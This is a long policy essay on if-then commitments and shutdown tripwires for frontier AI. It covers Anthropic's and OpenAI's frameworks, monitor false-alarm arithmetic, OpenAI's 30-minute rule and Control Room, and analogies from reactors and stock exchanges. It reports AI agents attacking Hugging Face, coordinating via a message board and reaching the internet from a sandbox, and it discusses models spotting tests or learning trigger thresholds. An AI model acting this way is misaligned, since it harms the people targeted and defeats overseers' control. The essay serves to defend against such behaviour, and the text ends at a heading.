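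In an if-then commitment, an AI developer names a dangerous capability and specifies the protections a model with that capability would need. It tests its models, leaving some margin for error, and holds back training or release until the protections are in place. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea in 2023 and wrote a detailed introduction to it, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He disclosed in the paper that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He has worked full-time at Anthropic since January 2025, mainly on its own version of these commitments.

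### One commitment, step by step

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could advise people on making chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such weapons, and very few of them would want to. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would weaken this protection.

He sets the trigger at a model that could guide someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, to a substantial chance (which might mean above 10%) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. If a model can do this, the developer may release it only in a form that reliably keeps even determined users from getting the advice, and must store the weights so securely that a terrorist group is highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't meet both conditions may not release the model or even keep it.

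The hard part is determining whether a model has the capability that triggers the commitment. The most direct test would have novices try to build a real weapon with the model's help, but nobody can run it. Researchers could instead give novices harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but such studies are slow and expensive. Researchers could also have an expert play a future model and advise novices over chat, which would show where advice helps most and supply material for quicker tests.

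Most of the tests in use when Karnofsky wrote were much simpler, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that fails them would probably make a poor adviser, but one that passes may still be far from dangerous, because answering questions is easier than guiding someone through a whole project.

Karnofsky proposes a buffer: developers must have the protections in place once tests suggest that the capability is fairly near, before there is proof that it has arrived. A developer that isn't ready by then will probably have to pause further training.

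People who expect the capability next year and people who think it will never arrive can still agree on such a commitment. The first group can expect strong protections soon, and the second can expect little expense beyond the tests.

### Deciding before the clock starts

In the timing model, responders lose time before they detect the copying and again at each step of escalation. A capability trigger takes effect before the copying begins, so neither delay holds up the protections it brings. Responders may still have to act quickly, but those protections will already be in place.

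Anthropic's limits on outbound data are a real example. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky writes that the company's policy led to a concerted effort on security, with these limits becoming a large part of it. The faster transfer in the earlier example took 17 minutes, which is too short a time to negotiate and install such a limit. Karnofsky considers the limits a pretty good bet, but he worries that the focus on protecting weights took effort away from less glamorous security work.

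The decision about an open-weight model has to come before release, so Karnofsky suggests a commitment not to publish the weights of a model that has the dangerous capability. He doesn't think this commitment is always warranted, because open models have large benefits and some risks might justify better security for closed models without justifying a ban on open ones.

His later paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), proposes criteria for choosing triggers. One is that the damage must be very high even after people have had a chance to react. Karnofsky looks for a real possibility of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. NotPetya, which caused around $10 billion in damage, is close to the lower figure. AI-assisted fraud might fail the test, because banks would improve their defences after the first incidents and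 prevent most later ones. The criterion therefore tends to select harms that do most of their damage before anyone can adapt.

Karnofsky ends up with six candidate triggers. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks, and the others are mass persuasion and the automation of AI research. Autonomous replication is not on the list. One of the cyber triggers is the ability to dramatically speed up the discovery or exploitation of valuable, previously unknown software flaws.

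### What happened to the replication threshold

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a framework that had a category for model autonomy. Google DeepMind (2024) included autonomy among its four original areas of risk. Anthropic went furthest, treating the ability to replicate and adapt autonomously as a trigger for stricter safeguards.

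The current documents look rather different. They are version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026).

| Company | Autonomous replication | Cyber capability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No threshold since October 2024 | No threshold |
| OpenAI | An area for research, with no threshold | "High" requires safeguards before release, "Critical" also during development |
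| Google DeepMind | No separate area for autonomy | A category of misuse risk with its own capability levels |

In October 2024, Anthropic moved replication out of its binding thresholds and made it a "checkpoint", which would lead to more testing and faster preparation but would not automatically require stricter safeguards. The company said that the original trigger had been a placeholder, and that the abilities it described did not call for the next level of protection. The current policy mentions the checkpoint only in its list of past changes.

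The explanation was reasonable at the time, because a model that can copy itself onto a rented server but can't break into anything or pay its bills is not much of a threat. But Anthropic made the change 19 months before Palisade published its replication tests, in which Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in most runs. Although Anthropic no longer has a replication threshold to adjust, that result is a good reason to reconsider where one should be, even though the targets were easy.

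The closest threshold in the current policy covers misaligned systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and could commit sabotage with irreversible consequences. An escape might fall under it, but that would be a matter of interpretation, and a trigger is supposed to settle such questions beforehand.

Google DeepMind has added an earlier warning level for cyber capability. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, "tracked" levels lead to assessment and proportionate measures once a risk is significant but not yet critical. This resembles Karnofsky's buffer. Google DeepMind (2025) applies the new levels only in certain areas.

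### Anthropic changes what it promises

Before 2026, Anthropic had committed not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still lists the protections that dangerous capabilities require, but it no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard if its competitors don't.

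Much of what Anthropic now promises is disclosure. It has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, along with a roadmap of safety goals that it says are not hard commitments. It also promises not to weaken its existing protections against its models helping with biological and chemical weapons.

Anthropic will still delay development if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can show they have catastrophic risk under control, in which case it will match them. Both commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate or dramatically speed up AI research. A model that was only very good at hacking or copying itself would not trigger either. If several companies are close together and nobody can tell how careful the others are, as seems to be the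 case now, Anthropic has not promised to delay. It can still choose to, as an April clarification made explicit (Anthropic, 2026).

Karnofsky led the rewriting of the policy and defends it mainly on the grounds that the old version implied protections nobody could build in time. Anthropic's leaders thought models might reach the next thresholds within two years, and the company would then have had to protect its weights even against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that without pausing, perhaps for years, while rivals carried on.

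Karnofsky also says the prospect of such a pause put enormous pressure on staff to find that a model was under the line, because they knew that declaring it over the line could badly damage Anthropic. He felt the pressure himself, but he doesn't think they made unreasonable calls. He expects the company to assess risks more honestly now that a bad result has no automatic consequence.

The third reason is that evidence about risk can be inconclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter protections, called ASL-3, because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. Nine months later, after a well-funded trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects this range of uncertainty to be wide. A company that paused within it would look alarmist, and its competitors would use the time to get ahead.

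A commenter on Karnofsky's post calls the change a meaningful breach of a promise. The commenter reports that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and had dismissed people who predicted it would not hold. The commenter had also told them that protection against state-backed hackers was unachievable, so the need for a revision was foreseeable. Karnofsky answers that the policy always allowed revisions and that he never saw a unilateral pause as a core goal, but he concedes that Anthropic is responsible for giving a different impression.

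The critic is right about the promise, and Karnofsky may still be right about the policy. A commitment to do something impossible was going to fail eventually, and it was probably better to change it openly than to distort the test results. But the change did more harm than he allows. Other companies, governments and Anthropic's own staff had planned around the old text and now have less reason to rely on the new one. His point about pressure also supports a different remedy, letting outsiders decide whether a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic has to commission a full outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out significant information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one.

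Revising these commitments is also slow. Karnofsky began pushing for the new policy in February 2025, and it took a year. Nobody could rewrite a commitment like this during a three-hour break-in, so protections that are already running will stay on. The commitments are weaker over longer periods, when a company can see that it is approaching a burdensome threshold and has time to move it.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

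OpenAI's framework was tested six months later. In early August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing, a judgment it dates to 7 August. The company required internal work with Astra to stop if it did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

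On 18 August, OpenAI gave more detail in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and said it would extend its framework to cover safeguards throughout training.

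OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that the model met the Critical threshold. In one test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws that the test's designers had not planted. In another, it found a way to take control of the underlying computer from a web page, through a browser built to prevent this. OpenAI had restarted the large run on 28 August, once the new security requirements were in place.

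The capability trigger accounts for the additional restrictions on Astra and part of the delay in its development and release, but OpenAI writes that the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident and served to secure its training systems. The case therefore shows that a company can act on a threshold before it is sure that a model has crossed it, but it is weaker evidence that a threshold alone would make a company stop training.

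In February, Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any leading company would unilaterally pause or slow down by a significant amount because of such a policy. OpenAI's pause is at least a partial counterexample. It lasted two weeks, which may not count as significant, and the incident gave the company a strong reason to pause apart from any such policy. But OpenAI did slow down while its competitors kept going, and it was able to resume within the month. Karnofsky's argument was about protections that might take years. For protections that take weeks to install, a commitment to pause looks more realistic than his argument suggests.

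An OpenAI model had arguably reached the Critical threshold in July. A model counts as Critical if it can carry out a novel cyberattack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face chose that target without being told to attack it, found unknown flaws and gained administrator access. If this met the definition, OpenAI should have required the stricter safeguards during development almost four weeks before 7 August.

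On the other side, hundreds of agents worked together for days and used logins that someone had left in a public dataset, which isn't obviously the same as one model defeating a well-defended target. OpenAI calls Astra, which had no part in the attack, the first model it has placed at this level. The threshold's wording allows either reading, and the company that decides between them is the one the stricter reading would burden.

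The July incident more clearly shows a gap below the Critical level. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level needs safeguards before release, but the research model in the attack was never meant for release. A threshold that controls only release does not address harm that begins inside the developer's test environment.

### Vague thresholds and tests that miss

Thresholds depend on words like "significantly", "dramatically" and "hardened", which honest people can apply differently. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes numbers, such as a doubling of the rate of progress, yet the company revised it in April and again in July 2026 and admits that it has been difficult to define precisely. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, it judged the model to be below an earlier version of this threshold, but said that the judgment was becoming harder and more subjective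 than it would like.

Karnofsky's remedy is to pair each trigger with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice within about a year. For the weapons example, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe but equally difficult task. If a model passes, no further test can show that it is harmless, so the developer should assume that it may have the capability and act accordingly, even though the threshold remains imprecise. Anthropic in May 2025 and OpenAI in August 2026 roughly followed this rule when they added protections because they could not rule out a capability.

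A test can also miss an ability that different instructions, better tools or a little more training may later bring out. In a review of its policy's first year, Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It had also planned to test early enough to leave a sixfold margin in effective computing power, but found that it couldn't predict abilities well enough to know how much protection such a margin gave. It dropped the fixed number in October 2024.

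The margin matters more for fast harms than for slow ones. A developer can correct its mistake after release if a model turns out to be slightly better than expected at helping with fraud, but it may not be able to if the model is better than expected at copying itself off the developer's servers.

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. After the July attack, OpenAI built a simulation from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether models that couldn't solve a task would attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra may have been better behaved, or it may have noticed that the opportunity was a trap, and the percentage alone doesn't show which.

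The July incident raises a further difficulty that Karnofsky's framework doesn't really address. ExploitGym was a capability test, and the harm came from running it. Developers therefore need strong containment before they know whether a model is dangerous enough to require it. In practice, they would have to assume that each new model is somewhat more capable than the last and set the test's containment accordingly.

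When a commitment relies on the expert judgment of the people who run the tests, its strength also depends on their position in the company. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Outsiders have little way of checking.

### Competitors who keep going

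If a careful company stops and the others don't, it may lose its influence while the dangerous capability arrives anyway. All the main versions of if-then commitments allow for this to some degree. In 2024, Karnofsky proposed escape clauses for cases where a less careful developer was close to building a more capable model. OpenAI reserves the right in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic based its 2026 revision on the same concern.

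Events in August 2026 gave some evidence of how rivals behave. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not join the pause, on the grounds that its own guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require one. Both companies were delaying some releases or giving selected partners access first, but neither was stopping. The leading companies also signed a joint letter on "pacing" AI development.

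The objection is strongest for capabilities that any competitor will soon offer to the public. If a rival's open-weight model can write the same exploits, one company's restraint only delays access to them. The objection is much weaker for self-exfiltration, because a developer that secures its systems before continuing to train protects against its own model escaping, whatever other companies do. The measures also tend to be limited, such as a cap on outbound data or two weeks of work on test environments, so the company gives up little of its competitive position. A commitment could reasonably include an escape clause for release decisions but not for containment.

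Karnofsky expected from the start that voluntary promises would not be enough, and he hoped that regulators would eventually enforce versions that had worked in practice. Some laws now require companies to publish their frameworks, a much weaker duty than following a particular threshold. OpenAI (2026) wrote a separate document for these laws in May and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The company argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, in late September, that developers should have to document the safety of a large training run before continuing it. It was still working on a framework to make this a rule.

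### Triggers that models may already have met

A final objection, which might be called the retroactive if-then argument, concerns past commitments. People wrote down triggers in 2023 and 2024, before they knew which models would meet them or which company would have to pay for the response. If models have since met those triggers, the promised measures should arguably apply now, even where the company has changed its policy.

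Several recent results may meet the conditions that earlier if-then proposals and commitments described. Claude Mythos, which far outdid Claude Opus 4.6 at writing exploits, fits Karnofsky's 2024 description of a model that dramatically speeds up the discovery or exploitation of unknown software flaws. Palisade's experiments come close to the autonomous replication that many people worried about. OpenAI's first framework allowed the company to continue developing a model only if its risk after safeguards was High or lower. Astra's capability is Critical, so under that rule OpenAI could have continued only if it judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk to High or lower.

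In some of these cases, the companies did take the measures. Anthropic at first gave only vetted organizations access to Mythos, although its policy contained no cyber threshold requiring this. OpenAI delayed Astra until it considered the safeguards sufficient. A defender of the companies could say that they responded to the actual danger, which is better than following wording from 2023.

Early triggers were also guesses. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that many of that year's tests and protections might look ill-conceived after another year or two. A model can meet a trigger's description without the expected harm following. Anthropic's search for evidence on biological weapons, for example, was long and inconclusive. It is also easy to remember only the old triggers that models have met.

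These are good replies to anyone who wants to apply the old texts literally. They are less convincing where a company removed a trigger without replacing it. Anthropic dropped the replication threshold on the grounds that the original level was too low to justify stricter safeguards. That was a reason to set a higher level, but two years later, with models far better at the task, the company still has not set one.

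## Pre-authorized tripwires that stop a running system

A capability trigger covers only the dangers that somebody thought to test for, and in July the test itself caused the harm. Developers therefore also need incident triggers. These save the most time when they lead to a pre-authorized stop, a shutdown approved in advance so that responders or software can carry it out at once, without first having to reach the chief executive or debate the consequences. Most of the difficulty in designing these tripwires comes from false stops, which are shutdowns that follow mistaken alarms.

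### Seven decisions to make in advance

The AI system in the earlier example sends large files to outside machines, either to copy itself out or to make an unregistered backup. A developer that wants a tripwire for this case has to decide seven things in advance. The table lists possible answers alongside those in a rule that OpenAI published in August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident.

| Part | Tripwire for the file transfer | OpenAI's rule |
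|---|---|---|
| Signal | Data leaving the machines that hold the weights | The model's internal activity, reasoning and actions |
| Threshold | More than 50 gigabytes in an hour to an unregistered address | A likely violation of a critical security boundary |
| Time for checking | None, because software blocks the transfer first | 30 minutes |
| If nobody answers | The block stays | Automatic termination, which OpenAI was still building |
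| Scope | One transfer | The activity behind the alert |
| Override | A security engineer from outside the team that runs the model | The teams on call, if they can show that the alarm is false |
| Restart | A matching backup record | A separate review of each workload |

These choices depend on one another. In the earlier example, a fast connection carried the whole file away in 17 minutes, so people can't check first and the software has to act alone. That is acceptable because the stop is so narrow that a false alarm only makes a backup finish late. It would be hard to justify stopping every copy of the model on the same evidence.

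A tripwire can stop as little as one session. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for long-running tasks that pauses a session when the model seems to be bypassing a limit. The user then reviews what happened and may let the model continue. A false stop therefore causes little disruption, but the user who can override it also wants the job finished, so this design suits minor overreach better than a possible break-in. OpenAI is also developing broader tools to halt all evaluations or all agents of a given type across the company. The widest stop covers every copy of a model, as when OpenAI locked the weights of its research model in July.

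The threshold needs several levels if the response is to vary with severity. OpenAI is writing a list of behaviours that require escalation, with a fixed response for each level. Examples include attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents. If the list had been in force, the message board that responders found on 27 June would probably have been enough on its own to require escalation.

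### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI runs several automatic checks before any person gets involved. Small classifiers, called probes, run on a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough checks. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists these as a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation.

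OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes after this monitoring flags a concern. If the concern is a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the alert pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they can't conclusively determine within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

If both half-hours run out, the pause comes about an hour after the monitors detect something. On 19 July, responders took 5.6 hours from the alert to the first stopped run. In the timing model with a doubling time of 50 minutes, one copy becomes slightly more than two in an hour, which is still manageable. The 17-minute transfer, however, would be over before anyone received an alert. The rule therefore suits break-outs that develop over hours, but theft of the weights needs a faster, automatic barrier.

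The rule also reverses the usual burden of proof, under which a run continues while whoever wants to stop it collects evidence that it is dangerous. Under OpenAI's rule, the run stops unless whoever wants to continue it can show that the alarm is false. This matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, as early evidence usually is. The uncertainty that OpenAI's staff faced on 27 June would have been a reason to pause under the August rule.

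However, OpenAI hasn't spelled out what counts as a false positive. The term could cover only alarms for behaviour that never happened, or also alarms for behaviour that happened but was harmless. If an agent scans a network during a hacking test, a tired responder could call the alarm a false positive because such tests involve scanning. The rule is much stronger under the narrower definition. OpenAI also writes that teams are "expected to" pause, which leaves room for judgment when the rule was supposed to replace it.

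A page may also go unanswered. In its technical report, OpenAI said it was working on infrastructure to end evaluations automatically if nobody responded within a short period. *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company eventually aims for fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, but that in early September the process still depended on people.

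### Two and a half hours in September

The arrangement failed in part on 20 September. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert went out about 12 minutes after an agent in a training run first reached the internet, and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

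The 30-minute rule probably applied, since the agent had reached the internet from a sandbox. If so, the pause came about two hours late. Detection accounted for only about 7% of the total delay, compared with 98% in July. OpenAI had fixed detection, previously the slowest part of its response, and most of the delay now came after it.

Automatically stopping the run when a page went unanswered wouldn't have helped, because somebody did answer. The staff member may have assumed the software would stop the run, though this isn't clear from Stan's account. An acknowledgement shows only that a person has seen the alert, so a safer design would keep the countdown going until someone either stops the run or records why the alarm is false.

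In November, OpenAI announced a much faster way to stop a running system. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every research workload that runs a model and halts output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps. The monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identifier. The next time the job requests model output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because permissions stay in temporary storage for a short time, and OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay further. Depending on the risk, monitors can now raise an alert or pause a job directly.

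If Control Room breaks down, or someone disables or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until Control Room is working again. Engineers call this failing closed. An agent therefore gains nothing by disabling the system, but a fault in it could halt OpenAI's frontier research all at once.

With a 35-second stop, nearly all the remaining time goes into detection and human checking. But Control Room only cuts an agent off from its model. This prevents the agent from planning or taking another step, but it doesn't stop programs already running elsewhere or an escaped copy of the weights.

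### What the monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds 20% overhead, which over a year equals the computing power that the monitored work uses in more than ten weeks. That is a lot of computing power for a company whose research depends on it, and it might tempt managers to narrow the coverage. OpenAI had already limited the coverage in August, when models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above, apart from Astra, needed monitoring only in reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools.

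The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company won't pass the cost on to customers because it comes from internal research. OpenAI did not say what share of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders can't calculate the total cost. The estimate also excludes the time people spend answering alerts, which could grow quickly if the same monitoring covered public products.

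### When a stopped system may start again

OpenAI's restart on 7 July showed that closing the known escape route is not enough before restarting a system. The developer also needs to know why the system looked for one, and whether anything it left behind would help the next run escape.

After the attack became known, OpenAI paused research runs of its frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. Some needed only the new controls, and others needed further changes. Reviewing them individually is slow, but it lets harmless work return early without setting a precedent for the rest.

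OpenAI seems to have gone further with a model trained for long tasks, which had shown failures that the company's existing tests missed. It paused internal access, built new evaluations from those failures, changed the model's training and added monitoring, then restored limited access. Developers can check this kind of restart condition because the new tests reproduce the old failure and the changed model has to pass them. The condition doesn't protect against a failure that nobody has seen yet, which is a good reason to restore access gradually.

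OpenAI wants developers to write safety documents before they continue a large training run, and its guidelines for these documents include investigations of misalignment incidents. Ideally the documents would amount to "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that matching the rigour of those industries will be hard. Some stops may be permanent. After the incident of 20 September, the company said it would not resume training that model.

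### What other developers have published

Axios describes Anthropic's approach as AI that monitors AI. The software flags suspicious behaviour, can stall a risky action and alerts people. Anthropic has focused more on testing whether its monitors can detect sabotage than on automatic shutdown. Stalling one action is a sensible tripwire because it gives a person time to check the action before it does any damage, while the rest of the session continues. But it works only if the monitor recognizes the action as risky.

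Salesforce's product for stopping agents also blocks the credentials an agent needs for its work. This can stop somewhat more than cutting off the model would, because a program the agent left running may need the same credentials. It doesn't block credentials the operator is unaware the agent has.

Monitors miss a substantial share of misbehaviour. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept pace with what models can do. More sensitive monitors would catch more misbehaviour but also produce more false alarms.

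### A hundred false alarms a day

Suppose a service handles a million sessions a day and its monitor raises a false alarm in one session out of 10,000. This would be a very accurate monitor, yet it produces 100 false alarms every day. Suppose also that there is one truly dangerous event a month, and that the monitor catches such events 90% of the time. The share of alarms that are true is

c × E / (c × E + f × S),

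where E is the number of dangerous events in a month, c the share of them that the monitor catches, S the number of sessions in a month and f the false-alarm rate. In a 30-day month there are 0.9 true alarms on average and 3,000 false ones, so about 0.03% of alarms are true.

Now suppose the developer acts only when two independent monitors, each as good as the first, raise an alarm about the same session. Both would raise a false alarm in one session out of 100 million, which is once every 100 days. About 73% of the joint alarms would be true, but the developer would miss 19% of dangerous events instead of 10%.

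| Arrangement | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor, a million sessions a day | 100 a day | 0.03% |
| Two independent monitors | One every 100 days | 73% |
| Two monitors, where the second repeats 1% of the first one's false alarms | One a day | 2.6% |
| One monitor, 1,000 sessions a day | One every 10 days | 23% |

All these inputs are assumptions. The third row shows that if just 1% of the first monitor's false alarms also set off the second, the share of true alarms drops from 73% to under 3%.

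Independence is hard to achieve because the two monitors usually look at the same thing. If both read the agent's written reasoning, one alarming but harmless passage may trigger both. Developers may also build both monitors on the same model or tune them on the same few past incidents. Even monitors with different inputs can make the same mistake when the situation is unusual. For example, a legitimate security test produces both suspicious reasoning and suspicious network traffic. The monitors detect these correctly, but neither one's input shows that somebody ordered the test.

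OpenAI's layers aren't independent signals in this sense, because each later layer examines only the cases that an earlier one forwarded. This should remove many false alarms, but later layers can't catch an event that the first one missed. A better second signal would come from a separate source, such as a record of how much data has left the company's systems. OpenAI is also adding decoys to its research systems. A decoy might be a login that no legitimate job would use, so an alarm from it would seldom be false, but it helps only if the agent happens to interact with it.

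The last row of the table is more encouraging because a research environment with 1,000 sessions a day would have only one false alarm every ten days from the same monitor. If as many dangerous events occur there as in the whole public service, which is plausible where developers test new models with safeguards off, almost a quarter of the alarms are true. A single signal may then justify a pause.

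### Which stops can be automatic

An automatic stop makes sense if false stops would do little harm at the rate the monitor will produce them. Pausing individual sessions easily meets this test. If the monitor wrongly paused a hundred sessions a day out of a million, it would annoy a hundred users until someone reviewed their cases. Blocking an unexplained transfer of weights also meets the test, because legitimate transfers are few and can wait. So does pausing a research run, where the main loss is computing time and some delay.

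A person should, however, confirm any stop that withdraws a model from every customer. If the stop were automatic, a single monitor would shut the service down about a hundred times a day. Even two truly independent monitors would shut it down by mistake three or four times a year, and some of the customers might be hospitals. The confirmation can follow OpenAI's pattern, with a short time limit and a shutdown if nobody can explain the alarm.

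A developer can combine the two. Software pauses the suspicious session or run within seconds, and people then decide whether to stop anything else. They can take the full 30 minutes with little added harm, provided the harm is confined to the part that has stopped. If hundreds of agents are already cooperating, as they were in July, pausing one leaves the others running, so the software should automatically stop the whole evaluation when it detects signs of coordination.

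The strength of evidence needed for the widest stops depends on how much harm would come from stopping a system unnecessarily and from failing to stop it when needed. The number of alarms limits only how much a developer can leave to software.

### Reactors and stock exchanges

Nuclear power plants have used automatic shutdown for decades. When measurements such as power or coolant pressure pass fixed limits, the protection system inserts control rods into the core, usually within a few seconds and without human approval. In many designs, electromagnets hold the rods up, so a loss of electricity also shuts the reactor down. Control Room's fail-closed design follows the same principle.

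Reactor designers also typically require at least two of three or four separate sensors to cross the limit before a shutdown, so one broken sensor can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent it. This works better for reactors than it would for AI monitors, because reactor sensors mostly fail independently and a pressure reading needs little interpretation. Around 1980, a typical American reactor shut itself down unexpectedly several times a year. The average is now less than once a year, largely because operators traced false shutdowns to faulty equipment and procedures and fixed them.

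A correct stop may not end the danger. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the reactor shut down within seconds of the first fault, but the fuel kept giving off heat, and part of the core melted after operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. At Chernobyl in 1986, the emergency shutdown probably helped set off the explosion, because the control rods briefly raised the power in the lower core as they went in. The practical lesson for AI developers is to rehearse a stop before relying on it. A rehearsal might have revealed the fault in the automatic stop that failed on 20 September.

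American stock exchanges use an automatic graduated response. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. In March 2020 the first limit halted trading on four days, and the index never reached the second. The steps add almost no delay because nobody has to deliberate at each level. This supports the point from the timing model that the delay at each step is a bigger problem than having steps at all.

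Trading also restarts automatically after a halt, which wouldn't suit AI agents. A halt gives frightened people time to think and find buyers. An agent that has escaped its sandbox will probably resume where it left off after 15 minutes, unless someone has changed something in the meantime.

China introduced a similar rule on 4 January 2016, and regulators suspended it on the evening of 7 January, after four trading days. A move of 5% in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day. Prices fell through both limits on the first day and again on the fourth, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening.

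The limits were too tight for a market as volatile as China's, and very close together. After the first halt, investors who wanted to sell knew that another small fall would lock them in until the next day, so they had a reason to sell quickly. Economists disagree about how much this incentive contributed to the fall. A developer could make a similar mistake by setting the threshold for a full shutdown only slightly above the threshold for a pause. Users who expected to lose access might rush to finish their work, and the extra activity could push the signal over the shutdown threshold.

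Unlike a share price, an AI system may itself learn about the trigger. A model might find a published threshold in its training data, or infer one from earlier pauses, and behave differently as a result. That argues for keeping the exact detection settings private while publishing the response and the time limits, so that outsiders can hold a company to them.

### Triggers that staff switch off and outsiders set off

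If 0.03% of alarms are true, responders have to clear about 3,300 false alarms for each real one. Someone who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 99.97% of the time. If one person from each of three teams spent the full 30 minutes on every alarm, the work would take 150 hours a day, or about 19 full shifts. Staff soon begin to skim, and the requirement to prove an alarm false becomes a formality. This alarm fatigue can undo the reversed burden of proof even if the rule never changes.

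A sudden flood of alarms has much the same effect. More than a hundred went off in the first minutes of the Three Mile Island accident, and the operators couldn't pick out the ones that mattered. An agent that breaks into several systems at once might produce a similar flood, so it helps if software groups related alerts into one notification.

People may also disable a trigger that stops their work too often. On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which exploded in April 2010 and killed eleven people, the general alarm no longer sounded automatically, so someone in the control room had to sound it. The rig's chief electronics technician testified that managers didn't want false alarms to wake the crew at night. The rig's owner defended the arrangement, and an automatic alarm might not have saved anyone. The change was a reasonable response to a real nuisance, but people make such changes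 one at a time without noticing how much protection they have given up.

Research teams at AI companies have an even stronger motive to switch off alarms, since a false stop can interrupt a run that has used millions of dollars of computing. Failing closed discourages a team from switching Control Room off, because doing so also stops the team's own work. But it doesn't prevent anyone from quietly raising the threshold or exempting a workload. A developer could require approval from outside the team for such changes and make every exemption expire after a few days. It could also count false stops and treat each one as a fault to repair, as reactor operators did, so that staff have a better remedy than switching off the alarm.

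A competitor or an extortionist could try to trigger a stop deliberately by making a model's behaviour look dangerous enough to shut it down for everyone. Such an attack achieves more when the automatic stop is wider. Websites that lock an account after several wrong passwords have a milder version of this problem, because anyone can lock out the owner by entering wrong passwords on purpose.

The best protection is to limit how much a stop affects based on where the signal came from. If suspicious behaviour in one customer's session can pause only that session or account, a person who provokes the alarm mostly stops their own work. Automatic stops with a wider effect should depend on signals that outsiders can't easily produce, such as traffic between the developer's own machines. Failing closed is riskier for public products than for research because an attacker who disables the control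 system takes the service away from every customer. According to 凤凰网, Control Room covers only research, and OpenAI's public services have separate arrangements for taking a model offline.

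## Who has the authority to order an immediate shutdown

OpenAI's Control Room can halt a job within 35 seconds of a decision, but someone must have the authority to make it. In the hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, the playbook lets the team leader order a shutdown while the chief executive is asleep, so the model goes offline soon after five in the morning. Without that provision, the team would have understood the problem just as quickly but would have had to wait for someone with authority to wake up.

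A company can stop whatever runs on its own machines without anyone's permission. A government may be able to force a company in its territory to stop. If the system, or a copy of it, runs in another country, the government can usually only request a shutdown.

### Inside the company

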